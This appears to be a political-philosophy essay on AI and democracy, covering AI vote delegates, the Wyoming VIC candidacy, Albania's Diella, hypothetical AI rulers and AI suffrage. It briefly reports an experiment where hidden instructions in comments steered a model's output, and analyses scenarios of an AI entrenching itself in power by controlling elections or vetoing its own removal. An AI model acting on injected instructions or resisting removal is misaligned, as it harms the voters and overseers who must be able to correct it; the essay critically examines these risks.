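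These replies show that democracy does not require every citizen to judge every question. But in each of these practices, some person still judges. Party officials decided how to rank the Senate candidates. A proxy either follows the voter's decision or makes one, and members of parliament can read a bill, or at least ask a colleague who has. With universal AI delegates, someone would still have written the bill, but it could become law without any voter or legislator ever considering whether it should.

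The human practices have other limits. British and Dutch proxies must be entitled to vote, so one member of the electorate acts for another. A Dutch voter may cast no more than two proxy votes, which prevents anyone from collecting hundreds. A member of parliament can explain a vote in public, change it when someone persuades her, and lose her seat over it. If a law made by AI delegates turned out badly, voters would have no politician to remove, and each citizen could truthfully say she had never looked at the law.

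### Where the voter stops voting

The word "delegate" covers several arrangements, in which the voter does less and less.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the voter does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers her questions | Marks the ballot |
| Draft ballot | Fills in the ballot | Changes or approves it |
| Revocable delegate | Casts her votes | May overrule or dismiss it |
| Permanent delegate | Casts her votes | Nothing |

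Many people already use AI for advice. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 people and found that about 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. In related experiments, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

Advice about which party to choose can be much worse. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the October 2025 election by giving them the views of imaginary voters. The chatbots recommended one of two parties, the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA, in 56% of cases. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. This is a failure of quality that better software could fix. A person who takes bad advice from a chatbot still casts her own vote, as she would if the advice came from her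 brother.

An AI might draft Anna's ballot by filling in her choices on thirty local questions and asking her to approve them. If she reads the ballot and changes two answers, she has voted on all thirty. If she approves it without looking, she has still accepted those particular answers, but she resembles the judge who signs a machine's drafts unread. The difference is that litigants may be owed the judge's attention, while a voter owes hers to nobody unless Mill is right. The law would also treat Anna's careless approval as a vote, just as it does when she votes for a party list without reading the names.

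A revocable delegate votes on a bill unless Anna steps in. When the delegate votes, she has appointed something to vote for her rather than voting on the bill herself, even if the delegate is accurate. If she tells it to vote yes on a particular bill, it only delivers her vote. But if she lets it decide questions she hasn't decided, nothing she does determines how her vote goes on any one of them unless she steps in.

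Appointing a delegate is a political act, like electing a representative, and the power to dismiss it matters. But that power protects a voter only if she uses it, and checking the delegate's votes takes time. If parliament votes 300 times a year and she spends five minutes checking each vote, she will need 25 hours. Habermolt's users spent far less time than that. The delegate could instead refer to her only the bills where its prediction of her vote was uncertain, or those on issues she had cared strongly about in the past. She would vote on those bills and leave the rest to the delegate.

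With a permanent delegate, Anna also gives up control over the appointment. If the delegate is perfect, it will follow every change in her views, so the outcomes will stay the same. But she could make it vote differently only by changing her own views, and she could not correct it if it stopped being accurate. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. A permanent delegate takes away much less than slavery, but the argument still applies to Anna's political freedom. It gives a reason to forbid permanent delegates even if we allow delegates that people can dismiss.

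### Shareholders already delegate

Shareholders routinely delegate their votes in company elections and resolutions. Many people own shares through a fund, whose managers usually vote on their behalf without knowing what they want. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy, such as one that favours environmental proposals. Fulay and colleagues report that only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot of this kind at Vanguard, one of the largest fund companies.

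One suggestion is to give each investor in a fund an AI representative trained on her answers to questions about her values. The representative would estimate the probability that she would support a proposal, and the fund would weight that estimate by the size of her investment. For example, suppose three investors have put £600, £300 and £100 into a fund, and their representatives estimate a 40%, 90% and 80% chance that they would vote yes. The weighted support is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 59%, so a fund that follows the majority would vote yes.

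Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each estimate to a yes or a no before adding them up. The £600 investor then counts as a no and the others as a yes. Support falls to 40%, and the fund votes no. This choice would not arise with real votes, because each investor would have said yes or no. Whoever designs a system of imperfect delegates may decide a close vote by choosing whether to round before or after adding.

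Few people would say that an investor loses something important when an AI votes her shares, for several reasons. Shareholders have votes in proportion to their money, not because they are equals. Companies can own shares and vote, so the role has never been only for humans. An investor who dislikes the result can usually sell, while a citizen cannot easily leave her country. The vote also exists largely to protect her own investment, and people may generally let an agent look after their property. Since most small investors do not vote, an AI representative might give them more influence than they have now, and its explanations might interest them in the company.

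The contrast is less clear when shareholders vote on a company's pollution or its treatment of workers, because they are then using power over other people, as Mill said voters do. Fulay and colleagues see shareholder voting as a test for AI representation in politics. It could show how accurate the representatives are and whether shareholders keep checking them, but not that citizens may delegate in the same way, because the objections about judgment and trust mostly do not apply to someone protecting her savings.

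### One supplier and millions of votes

If millions of delegates ran on one company's model, that company could gain power over the whole electorate. This problem is separate from whether any one person may delegate her vote. It would also arise if a single firm of human delegates held ten million proxies.

Suppose that 30 million people vote on a bill and it would pass by 51% to 49%, a margin of 600,000 votes. Ten million of them use delegates from the same company. The bill would fail if slightly more than 300,000 of those delegates, about 3%, voted no instead of yes. Each delegate could still be about 97% accurate over many bills, which most owners would consider excellent. An owner who found a wrong vote could not tell from that one mistake that all the mistakes on that bill favoured the same side.

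This could happen without anyone intending it. In the Brazilian experiment, the models were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, so such a model's errors might consistently hurt one party. An outsider could also cause it. In a separate experiment, Gudiño-Rosero found that instructions hidden in one participant's comments could change the group statement that a language model wrote.

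In the 2024 experiment, he and his co-authors pointed to competition as a safeguard, since people who can switch suppliers are harder to manipulate. He goes further in his thesis, arguing that citizens should control the model, code and data behind their delegates. As an alternative, he suggests modelling elected representatives from their public records, which would require no private data about citizens. He favours using these models to support human decisions and does not recommend handing political decisions to autonomous AI.

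Lavi's most pressing worry is power, because only a central authority could set up a delegate for every citizen, and the people running that authority would have to give up their own power once the system worked. Lavi hopes that open-source AI might help people build such a system without the large technology companies.

Privacy makes the system harder to supervise, because owners need a record of how their delegates voted. But an employer or a violent husband could demand to see that record, and a vote buyer could use it to check that he got what he paid for. The secret ballot prevents this by leaving voters with no proof of how they voted. Lavi replies that people now care less about political privacy and may not need it once power is widely distributed, but this does little to help a woman whose husband reads her delegate's record.

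An electoral authority could test delegates without publishing anyone's votes. It could ask a random sample of owners how they would vote on a bill, compare their answers with their delegates' votes, and check whether the errors favoured one side. It could also limit how many delegates ran on any one model, much as Dutch law limits proxies. This would make it harder for one company to swing a vote, but different models may still make similar mistakes. Some Habermolt users ran their own agents, probably on a wider range of models, but those agents' opinions were as alike as those the site's agents wrote alone.

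## AI candidates and ministers, and whether an electorate can give up its power

An AI delegate casts one person's vote, but an AI in office would have power over everyone, including the people who voted against it. No electorate has yet chosen an AI, but a man in Wyoming has asked voters to elect one, and the government of Albania has given an AI the title of minister.

### The candidate who promised to obey a chatbot

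In 2024 Victor Miller, a librarian, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reports that he told voters he would govern through VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), a chatbot he had built and modelled on OpenAI's GPT-4. Miller called himself its "meat avatar". StateScoop reports that he would have attended ribbon-cuttings and signed the papers that made VIC's policies official.

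Only a qualified elector may run for office in Wyoming. Chuck Gray, the secretary of state, argued that this "necessitates being a real person" (quoted in Powell Tribune's *Can voters elect an AI for mayor*) and asked Cheyenne's city clerk, Kristina Jones, to reject the application. But he acknowledged that Miller himself was qualified, and Jones kept him in the race. She said that Miller was the real candidate. Lange (2024), in *Wyoming Voters Deserve Better Than The Circus In Cheyenne*, points out that Jones never claimed a bot could run, although headlines suggested that she had approved an AI candidate.

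Wyoming may let candidates appear on the ballot under the name by which people generally know them, but the county clerk refused to print "VIC" for Miller. Lee (2024) explained in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* that he had told many interviewers that he and VIC were separate. His claim to the name weakened as he said more clearly that VIC would govern.

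Miller received 327 of the 11,036 votes in the August primary, about 3%, and finished fourth of six candidates.

He tried again in 2026, for the US Senate, and asked to appear on the Republican primary ballot as "Victor". The state told him to resubmit the form and confirm that he was a qualified elector and not a bot. He sued, alleging that no other candidate had to do this (McFarland, *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*, 2026). On 29 May a federal court refused to order the state to list him while the case went on, because it thought he was unlikely to win the lawsuit (for the state's account, see Wyoming Secretary of State, *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot*, 2026). Official results from one county show five candidates in the August primary, and he is not among them.

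If Miller had become mayor, VIC's power would have depended on a promise he could have broken at any time. Some countries refuse to recognise such promises. France's constitution voids any binding instruction to a member of parliament, and Germany's says that members are not bound by orders. But a mayor who kept the promise would have been like the judge who signs drafts without reading them. Gray's rule keeps an AI off the ballot but does not stop a mayor from letting one decide for him, and it is hard to see how a rule could do more. Miller says the state cannot exclude a candidate for his views. Other candidates promise to follow a party or a religious teaching, and voters can take that into account.

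Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026) mentions that OpenAI shut VIC down in 2024. If VIC had been running Cheyenne, a company in California would have removed the city's government without asking its residents.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella launched in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, according to a government profile reproduced in Javanews.al's *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. That month the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister responsible for public procurement. He argued that AI would reduce corruption by leaving officials less discretion over contracts. Albanians had elected their parliament in May, so none of them had voted for an AI minister.

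Nobody had quite appointed Diella as a minister on paper either. Albania's president signed decrees for 16 ministers but none for Diella, according to a Bulgarian news report from the time, *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър*. The decrees that appointed Rama and his government instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister".

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those provisions, arguing that the president had invented a kind of minister unknown to the constitution. The court dismissed their request on 8 October 2026 without deciding whether an AI may be a minister, and published its reasons a month later. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), an Albanian report on the judgment, reports that the court found no general rule to review, since the provisions concerned only one prime minister.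 The court also held that the members could not bring a dispute about powers that were not their own.

The court found that Albania had no AI minister in any legal sense. It described Diella as a platform that helps process data on public contracts, has no legal personality and cannot act independently. Diella does not belong to the Council of Ministers, so the rules about who may become a minister did not apply to it. The court also said that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official or body holding the power always answers for what the system does. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court added that institutions must be able to suspend such a system if someone might have manipulated it.

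Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the case, because a minister has to be a natural person who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions. Their colleagues had not said that an AI could take that responsibility. The disagreement was partly about whether the title of minister matters beyond image, and the dissenters thought it did. They had a point, because a voter who has heard that a machine is the minister may not realise that she should blame Rama if a road contract goes to the wrong firm.

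The decrees remain in force, and Diella keeps its title. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has sued over the use of her image. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she agreed to appear as an assistant on a website and says nobody asked her about becoming a minister. The article also quotes Rama's joke that Diella is his daughter and "very loyal to her father".

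### A referendum for Landru

Cheyenne's voters could legally elect only Miller, and Diella has no power of its own, so we need an imaginary case to ask whether voters may authorise an AI to rule. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) imagines an AI called Landru, named after a computer in Star Trek, that studies what the whole population wants and proposes policies that nearly everyone agrees are better than the politicians' own. The politicians start to adopt its proposals unchanged. When one of them eventually ignores its advice and things go badly, the angry public votes in a referendum to let Landru decide everything from then on.

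This would be epistocracy with a machine as the expert. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy by humans in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing an ignorant electorate to an ignorant jury, since both impose decisions on people who are entitled to competent ones. If that argument supports giving informed citizens more power, it supports giving power to Landru even more strongly, because Landru by assumption knows more than any of them.

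Landru also avoids an insult that comes with human epistocracy. A country that gives graduates an extra vote tells a bus driver without a degree that his judgment counts for less than a graduate's. Under Landru, the bus driver and the professor are equal because neither has any power. Landru can also answer Estlund's question about what makes it boss in a way that an unelected expert can't, by saying that the voters chose it.

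Slater still thinks something would be missing. He compares the public to an employer who has told an assistant to make important decisions for her. The assistant doesn't wrong her by making them, but she has not made them herself, even if she would have decided the same way. Slater believes that a people, like a person, should be the author of its own life, and that authorising decisions once is not enough for this. The public has to keep authorising what the government does, and has to know enough about the reasons to be responsible for the results.

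He does not say how often the public must vote or how much it must know. He considers "approval elections", in which people would decide at intervals whether to keep Landru, and accepts that regular ones might be enough. His argument is therefore an objection to the referendum in his story, but not to every elected AI. He also counts voting for a representative as authorisation, although few voters could explain most of what their representative does.

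### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill calls it a radical and pernicious mistake to say, as people commonly did in his time, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He says a good despot would need to be all-seeing, because the job would require following the work of every branch of government in every district. No human could do that, but Mill supposes for the sake of argument that one could, and asks what would become of the people under such a ruler.

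He thinks they would become passive. Few people think hard about public questions when their thoughts will have no effect. They would also care less about each other, because someone who has nothing to do for his country stops caring for it. Even perfect laws would not prevent this, since the harm comes from having no part in making them. Mill even says that in an advanced country a good despotism does more damage than a bad one, because it does more to make people passive. He thinks the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans to submit to the harsher rule of Tiberius.

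Mill's objection is instrumental, but it concerns what being ruled does to people, however well the ruler decides, so it is not about decision quality as defined here. An AI might try to solve this problem by encouraging public debate and leaving some decisions to local councils. Mill considered a despot who did the same. Free citizens would form opinions, and sooner or later most of them would oppose him. If he gave way whenever that happened, he would be a constitutional king, not a despot. Otherwise, he would have to silence them or govern against their will. An AI that succeeded in making people active citizens would face the same choice.

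How much this counts against an AI government depends on how active citizens are now. In Cheyenne, a city of about 65,000 people, voting for mayor took a few minutes, and most residents did not vote. Mill expected much of the benefit of participation to come from jury service and parish offices, where ordinary people had to deal with other people's problems face to face. If he was right, an AI that took over juries and town councils could harm citizens more than one that ran the treasury. People might also use the time they gained to become better scientists or parents. Mill would reply that those are private achievements, and that a nation of excellent scientists could still be unable to govern itself if it had to.

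### Can a machine be anyone's superior?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people can object to being set below another person in a social hierarchy, even when that person treats them well. This objection does not depend on any effect on character. A servant whose master is always kind has no complaint about the master's decisions but may still object to having a master. In Kolodny's view, democracy avoids this kind of hierarchy when all citizens have an equal opportunity to influence what the government does.

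Kolodny's complaint is about relations between people, so it does not obviously apply to a machine. A driver who waits at a red light obeys it, but nobody would call the light her superior. Sparks and Jayaram's defence of automation would also apply to Landru, as long as no human controlled it.

In practice, as with an AI judge, whoever controls the machine becomes the superior. Rama's joke about a loyal daughter illustrates this, as does OpenAI's power to switch VIC off. If citizens shared that control equally by voting on how the AI should work, they would still be governing themselves. If they put the AI beyond anyone's control, they would have no human superior, but they would also be unable to correct the AI.

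The AI might also be more than a tool. If it had aims of its own, expected obedience, and could grant or refuse favours, people would begin to flatter it and worry about its moods. It would then look very much like a king, even though it was made of silicon, just as kind and clever visitors from another planet would if they took over. Defenders of AI rule could therefore weaken their case by arguing that Landru truly understands and cares about its subjects, because the more it resembles a person, the easier it is to see it as a superior.

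### Whether refusing an AI overrides the voters

Some critics of democracy would prefer a different alternative to it. In *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions* (*AI Ethics Journal*), Arandjelovic (2021) argues that AI should help replace democracy with a mixed constitution, in which voters would decide some matters, experts others, and perhaps randomly chosen citizens still others. He points out that children cannot vote, yet nobody thinks their lives matter less, so people can have equal worth without equal political roles. He also notes that nobody proposes a popular vote on which medicines to approve. AI could help change people's minds, for example through games that let players try out different designs for a parliament.

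Yet Arandjelovic firmly rejects letting an AI without sentience make laws. He says political decisions involve value judgements, which nobody can formalise even in principle. He cites Arrow's theorem as one sign of the difficulty. It proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. But the theorem applies to human voters and parliaments as much as to machines, and a language model learns from examples, so it does not need formal rules about values. Arandjelovic has also argued that most people lack the understanding to choose policies, so he needs a stronger reason for refusing a machine that has it.

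Even he insists that a government's legitimacy must come from the people it governs, and that they must be able to take back power by calling a referendum to suspend it.

If 60% of Cheyenne's voters had wanted VIC as mayor, an official who kept it out would have been overriding them. Election laws routinely override voters, though it seems strange to do so in the name of democracy. The US Constitution bars anyone under 35 from the presidency, and anyone who has already won it twice, however popular they are. Voters can accept such limits because they can campaign to change them, and VIC's supporters could likewise campaign to change who may be a candidate.

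If they succeeded, it would be harder to justify refusing VIC. Critics would have to explain why voters, who are free to elect a foolish person, may not elect a wise machine. The dissenting judges in Albania would say that someone must bear responsibility for the government's decisions. On Slater's account, the voters could bear it if they understood what they were choosing and could choose again.

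### Three ways to hand over power

Suppose 6 million of a country's 10 million voters vote to give an AI the powers of a president and parliament. They might do this on any of three terms.

On the first, the AI governs for four years and then faces an election against human candidates. The 4 million who opposed it are much like the losers of any election. They have as much say as anyone else over whether it stays, so Kolodny's complaint is about as weak as it is under an elected president. Mill even accepted temporary dictatorship in an emergency, when a free people chose it. Humans would have to run the election and count the votes, since an AI in charge of both could keep itself in office indefinitely.

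The larger danger is that the power to dismiss the AI would slowly become useless. After 40 years without human ministers, voters might keep an AI they disliked because nobody else knew how to pay the pensions. A country could guard against this by having human officials take over each ministry for a few weeks a year, as airline pilots fly by hand to keep in practice.

Under the second set of terms, voters can remove the AI only if it agrees. One argument for this is that if the AI judges everything else better than the voters do, it presumably also judges better whether it should go. People sometimes bind themselves this way, as when a man at a party gives a friend his car keys and tells her not to return them if he is drunk. Constitutions also bind whole peoples by requiring more than a simple majority to change them.

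But the man gets his keys back in the morning, and the people who can block a constitutional change are other citizens. If removing the AI took a two-thirds majority, about 3.3 million voters could keep it in office against the wishes of the rest. If removal required the AI's agreement, it could stay even if all 10 million wanted it gone. Denmark accepted similar terms with a human ruler in 1660 and 1661, when its estates, under some military pressure, made Frederick III a hereditary king with absolute power. Absolute rule lasted until 1848, when one of his successors agreed to give it up.

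Under the third set of terms, the transfer is permanent, and even the AI cannot end it. An AI that discovered a serious fault in itself would have to keep governing. Mill's argument that nobody may sell himself into slavery, discussed earlier with permanent delegates, is stronger here because far more freedom is at stake.

People who care only about results should also dislike this arrangement. The equal-quality assumption is about how well the AI decides now, but a permanent transfer relies on it to decide well forever. If it had a 1% chance of going badly wrong each year, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years. Voters who could still dismiss the AI might mistakenly dismiss a good one, but they could bring it back at the next election.

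### Those who voted against and those born later

The 6 million who voted for a permanent ruler gave up their own political power, but one person cannot consent for another, so they could not give up the power of the other 4 million. Rousseau raised this problem when he asked how a hundred men who want a master get the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He concluded that majority rule must itself rest on an earlier unanimous agreement.

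Viehoff argues that the losers of a vote should obey the result because everybody had an equal say. This is a more promising reason than the claim that everyone once agreed to majority rule, which few philosophers now believe. It applies well to a tax or a four-year term, because the losers can go on arguing and still count as equals at the next vote. But if a majority votes to transfer power permanently, the losers would have to accept, out of respect for everyone's equal say, a result that abolishes it. Someone might object that the transfer leaves everyone equal, since the winners lose their votes too. But the winners have permanently got the government they wanted, and the losers can never try to persuade them otherwise.

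A unanimous vote would answer this complaint, because nobody would be outvoted, but it would not bind people born later. Rousseau thought that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because their freedom belongs to them. Every later generation would live under a ruler that their ancestors had chosen and that they could not refuse.

Majorities often make decisions that later generations cannot undo, such as flooding valleys to build reservoirs or burying nuclear waste that will be dangerous for thousands of years. People born later have to live with the reservoir, but they can decide what to do about it. Constitutions are a closer comparison, since nobody alive today voted for the American one. Americans can still amend it, although this is very hard. Germany's constitution forbids some amendments altogether, including any that would abolish democracy.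 This also binds people who never agreed to it, but it protects their power to govern themselves, which the permanent transfer takes away.

How long one generation may bind the next depends partly on how long people live. Slater mentions a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. A woman who turned 18 the year after one of those votes would be 67 at the next. With an election every four years, everyone could vote by about age 22. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and he suggested that no constitution or law should last longer than that without being renewed.

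## Whether an AI could be a voter in its own right

An AI could cast one vote among many on its own behalf, whereas an AI delegate votes on a citizen's behalf. No country gives an AI its own vote, though a few American towns let companies and trusts vote. Several American states have passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person.

### No examination for voters

Modern democracies do not base adults' right to vote on how well they judge. By the same standard, using a vote well would not be enough to qualify an AI for one, even though a current language model can compare two parties' tax plans faster than any human voter.

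Many American states used to require people to pass a literacy test before they could register to vote. In the South, the main aim was to keep Black citizens from voting. Local officials chose the questions and marked the answers. In 1966 the US Supreme Court described a white man in Louisiana whom the registrar passed after he was told to interpret the state constitution and wrote "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965 and throughout the country in 1970, and made the ban permanent in 1975.

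Dishonest marking is a reason to abolish only those literacy tests that are marked dishonestly. In 1959 the Supreme Court accepted literacy tests in principle, provided that officials did not use them to discriminate. Ten years later it recognised that even an honest test could shut out Black adults whose county had sent them to worse schools. Honest marking and equal schools would meet both objections, but few people would want the tests back even then. A woman who failed because she could not name her representative would still pay taxes and could still go to prison, yet she would have no say over the people who set the taxes and define the crimes.

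Competence alone therefore cannot earn an AI a vote. A visiting foreign professor may understand an election better than the locals and still cannot vote in it, and the same would be true of an AI that understood politics perfectly. An AI with some other claim to a vote would likewise not lose it by misunderstanding inflation. We need to explain why an ignorant citizen is entitled to vote and the visiting professor is not.

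### Affected by the law or subject to it

Political philosophers usually base the right to vote on a person's relation to a government. Under the all-affected principle, people have a claim to vote if their interests are at stake, and under the all-subjected principle, they have one if they are bound by the laws. The professor will have gone home before most of the new laws take effect, so neither principle gives her much of a claim.

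In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg apply both principles to AI. They assume that being a machine is not in itself a reason for exclusion, so an AI that resembled humans in every way relevant to democracy should have a vote. They argue that both principles need further conditions to settle who belongs in the electorate.

Governments affect AI systems, since they can restrict a system or order its owner to switch it off. Whether the all-affected principle includes the system therefore depends on whether it has interests. Anything organised towards a goal has interests in a thin sense, but that sense seems too broad to decide who gets a vote. It covers a chess program, which does better with more computing time, much as a plant does better with more water. It also covers a flu virus, which would then be entitled to a say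 in vaccination spending because that spending affects it.

The all-subjected principle has a similar problem if being subject to the law just means being a legal person. A legislature can make almost anything a legal person. New Zealand's made the Whanganui River one in 2017, and nobody concluded that the river should vote. This test can also exclude people who plainly belong in the electorate. Slave codes in the American South treated enslaved people as property but still punished them for crimes. A legislature could hardly have justified denying them the vote on the ground that it had already denied them legal personality.

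Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore consider a more demanding test, on which a being is subject to the law only if it can follow the law and recognise its authority. Following the law in this sense means doing what it requires because the law requires it. A driver on an empty road at night may stop at a red light for that reason, but she keeps away from a cliff edge because of the drop. Someone watching her would see her regularly do both, but would not see her reasons. To recognise the law's authority, a being must be able to ask whether a government has the right to be obeyed. That is a moral question, and Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg are unsure whether any AI will ever be able to ask it.

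### Moral patients and political agents

Their solution adds two conditions that do not depend on any relation to the government. The voter must be a patient, whose interests count for its own sake, and an agent, able to form political judgments and act on them.

To be a patient, a being might need to be able to plan its own life, or it might only need to be conscious. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg prefer consciousness, because if only planners were patients, governments could ignore the interests of small children. But babies and pigs are conscious too, so Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg also require agency. They think the two principles already support both conditions. One principle gives affected people a say so that they can influence what happens to them, which only an agent can do. The other gives a say to people who are subject to the law to protect their freedom, and only a being with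 interests of its own has a freedom worth protecting.

A present-day chatbot is hard to classify. In 2022 it was safe to write that no AI could reason about morality in a sophisticated way. Language models now discuss the justice of a law at length, and in Posner and Saran's experiment GPT-5 applied the law more consistently than federal judges did. But a chatbot will argue for a wealth tax with one user and against it with the next, and it is not obvious which position is its own. It is also unclear what the voter would be. It could be the model, which the company may replace next month, or each conversation the model is holding at that moment, most of which will end within the hour.

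It is even harder to tell whether a chatbot has interests. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree, and that many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are consistent with some existing systems having at least a little of both. That uncertainty may be a good reason not to mistreat a chatbot, but it is a weaker reason to give it a vote, because a vote is power over other people, who would be harmed if the chatbot turned out to feel nothing.

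A sentient AI without political judgment is an easier case. A care robot that felt pain and fear but had no idea what a government is would be like a five-year-old, whose interests count even though she has no vote. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents cast a vote for each of their children. If guardians voted for robots in the same way, the guardian would probably be the owner, who would gain a vote with every robot he bought. It seems better for people to use their own votes on the robots' behalf, as Dutch voters do for animals when they vote for the Party for the Animals.

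However, many democracies do not apply the agency condition strictly to humans. In 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that kept adults under full guardianship from voting, and Spain had abolished a similar exclusion the year before. Some of the people who gained the vote may understand as little about government as the robot does. A defender of the condition can fairly reply that these countries still value political judgment but refuse to test individuals for it because officials have abused such tests. But this reason for not testing is weaker for AI, since officials could test one copy of a model and learn about all the others, with much less room for prejudice against any individual. Alternatively, the defender can say that disabled adults are members of the community whatever they understand. In that case membership gives them the vote, and the robot's lack of judgment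 would not be enough to exclude it.

The opposite case is a capable AI without interests. It might know more constitutional law than anyone in the country, but nothing would go better or worse for it under any government. A town that refused it a vote would wrong nobody. The town might still give it one, for example to break ties, but would do so for the citizens' benefit and could take the vote away without asking the AI.

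Some philosophers think a being can have interests without being conscious, as long as it has preferences. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that engineers could design minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. On the preference view, such a mind would have an interest, but one that no town council could affect. Whether an AI has a stake in an election may therefore depend on which preferences its makers gave it.

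A sentient AI capable of political judgment would meet both conditions. Under Shulman and Bostrom's principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. A companion principle applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Anyone who accepts both principles but would deny such an AI the vote needs a reason other than its being artificial.

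Lack of membership in the political community might be a reason to deny AIs the vote, even if they can feel and judge. Foreigners can do both, and most countries keep them out of national elections. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that an AI working as an administrator or a personal assistant could be closer to us socially than strangers on the other side of the world. Foreigners can also often become citizens after living in a country for some years, but it is difficult to say where an AI lives. An AI that runs in a data centre in Ireland and spends its day talking to people in Ohio has no obvious constituency, and it could move to a closely contested one the night before an election.

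### The town with 10,001 copies

Suppose a town of 10,000 voters gives a vote to every AI that meets both conditions. Someone then makes 10,001 copies of an AI that agrees with him. The copies could outvote all the humans in the town. He would rarely need that many. If the humans were split 5,200 to 4,800, the smaller side could win with 401 copies. At $50 to run each copy long enough to register and vote, those 401 copies would cost him about $20,000.

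*Ideas wanted*, a post on the LessWrong forum, raised this problem for "ems", human minds copied into software, and asked readers what would happen to the principle of one person, one vote. British landowners in the 18th and 19th centuries did something similar by splitting their estates on paper to create extra voters, who met the property qualification and voted as the landowner wished. But a landowner had to find a real person for each plot. Having children is also a slow way to gain votes, because they cannot vote for 18 years and may then disagree with their parents.

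Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital populations could change as much within a fraction of a lifetime as human populations do over centuries. If every mind had an equal vote, a digital supermajority would be entitled to political control, including over welfare payments and property rules. Humans who depended on a pension would then rely on voters with different needs, who might be able to live for a year on the energy that keeps a human alive for a few days.

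Whether identical copies of an AI should each have a vote depends partly on why voters have votes. If a vote is valuable as a judgment, 10,001 copies that read the same leaflet and reach the same conclusion add no more than one would, because they will all have made the same mistakes. But if a vote protects someone with something to lose, there may be 10,001 beings who each need protection. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, though they also say that related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. A stake in the result is the best reason for the ignorant citizen to have a vote, and it is also the copies' strongest claim to votes of their own.

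An AI's stakes in a decision can cause trouble even if the AI is never copied. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that might think so much faster than humans that they live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. A law that lasted one year would govern such a mind for longer than a human lifetime. If votes were proportional to stakes, that AI might deserve hundreds of them. Equal votes would prevent this, but only by giving up proportionality.

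### Remedies for copying

The town could change its voting rules in several ways. The table shows what each would give the owner of 10,001 copies.

| Rule | Votes for the copies |
|---|---|
| One vote each | 10,001 |
| One vote per lineage | 1 |
| Fixed share for all AIs | For example, 500 between them |
| Waiting period of 18 years | None at first, then 10,001 |
| No vote for AIs | None |

Under the lineage rule, an AI and all its copies share a single vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans. A rule that passes this test is not a prejudice against machines. They think that if people could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share her vote with her copies.

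The rule seems right on the day of copying, when the copies have the same memories and want the same things. It is harder to defend 20 years later, when one copy may be a nurse in Leeds and another a composer in Lagos, with different friends and opposite politics, and each still has 1/10,001 of a vote. Identical twins also begin as one embryo, yet each has a full vote. The town could let copies apply for separate votes once they had become different enough, but then an owner would have a reason to make them different quickly.

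A lineage is also hard to define. An owner could retrain each copy a little and claim to have made 10,001 new minds. If the town treated every model built from the same base as one family, minds with little in common might have to share a vote. Under a stricter rule, the town would recognise a new voter only if making it took about as much time and money as raising a child. This would remove most of the advantage of copying, though a rich owner could still buy more voters than a poor one.

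A fixed share avoids these questions because the number of AIs no longer matters. If all AIs together have 500 votes, creating a million more AIs changes nothing for the humans. But 500 votes would still decide an election that humans had split 5,200 to 4,800. Owners would also compete to fill the AI share with copies of their own AIs, so the town would still need a lineage rule or something like it to divide the 500 votes.

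New Zealand's history shows another weakness of fixed shares. In 1867 its parliament created four seats for Māori voters, and the number stayed at four for more than a century, regardless of changes in the Māori population. If an electorate fixed the AI share while AIs were few, a large population of AIs might later have much less power per head than any human. Humans could raise the share, but only by voting to reduce their own power.

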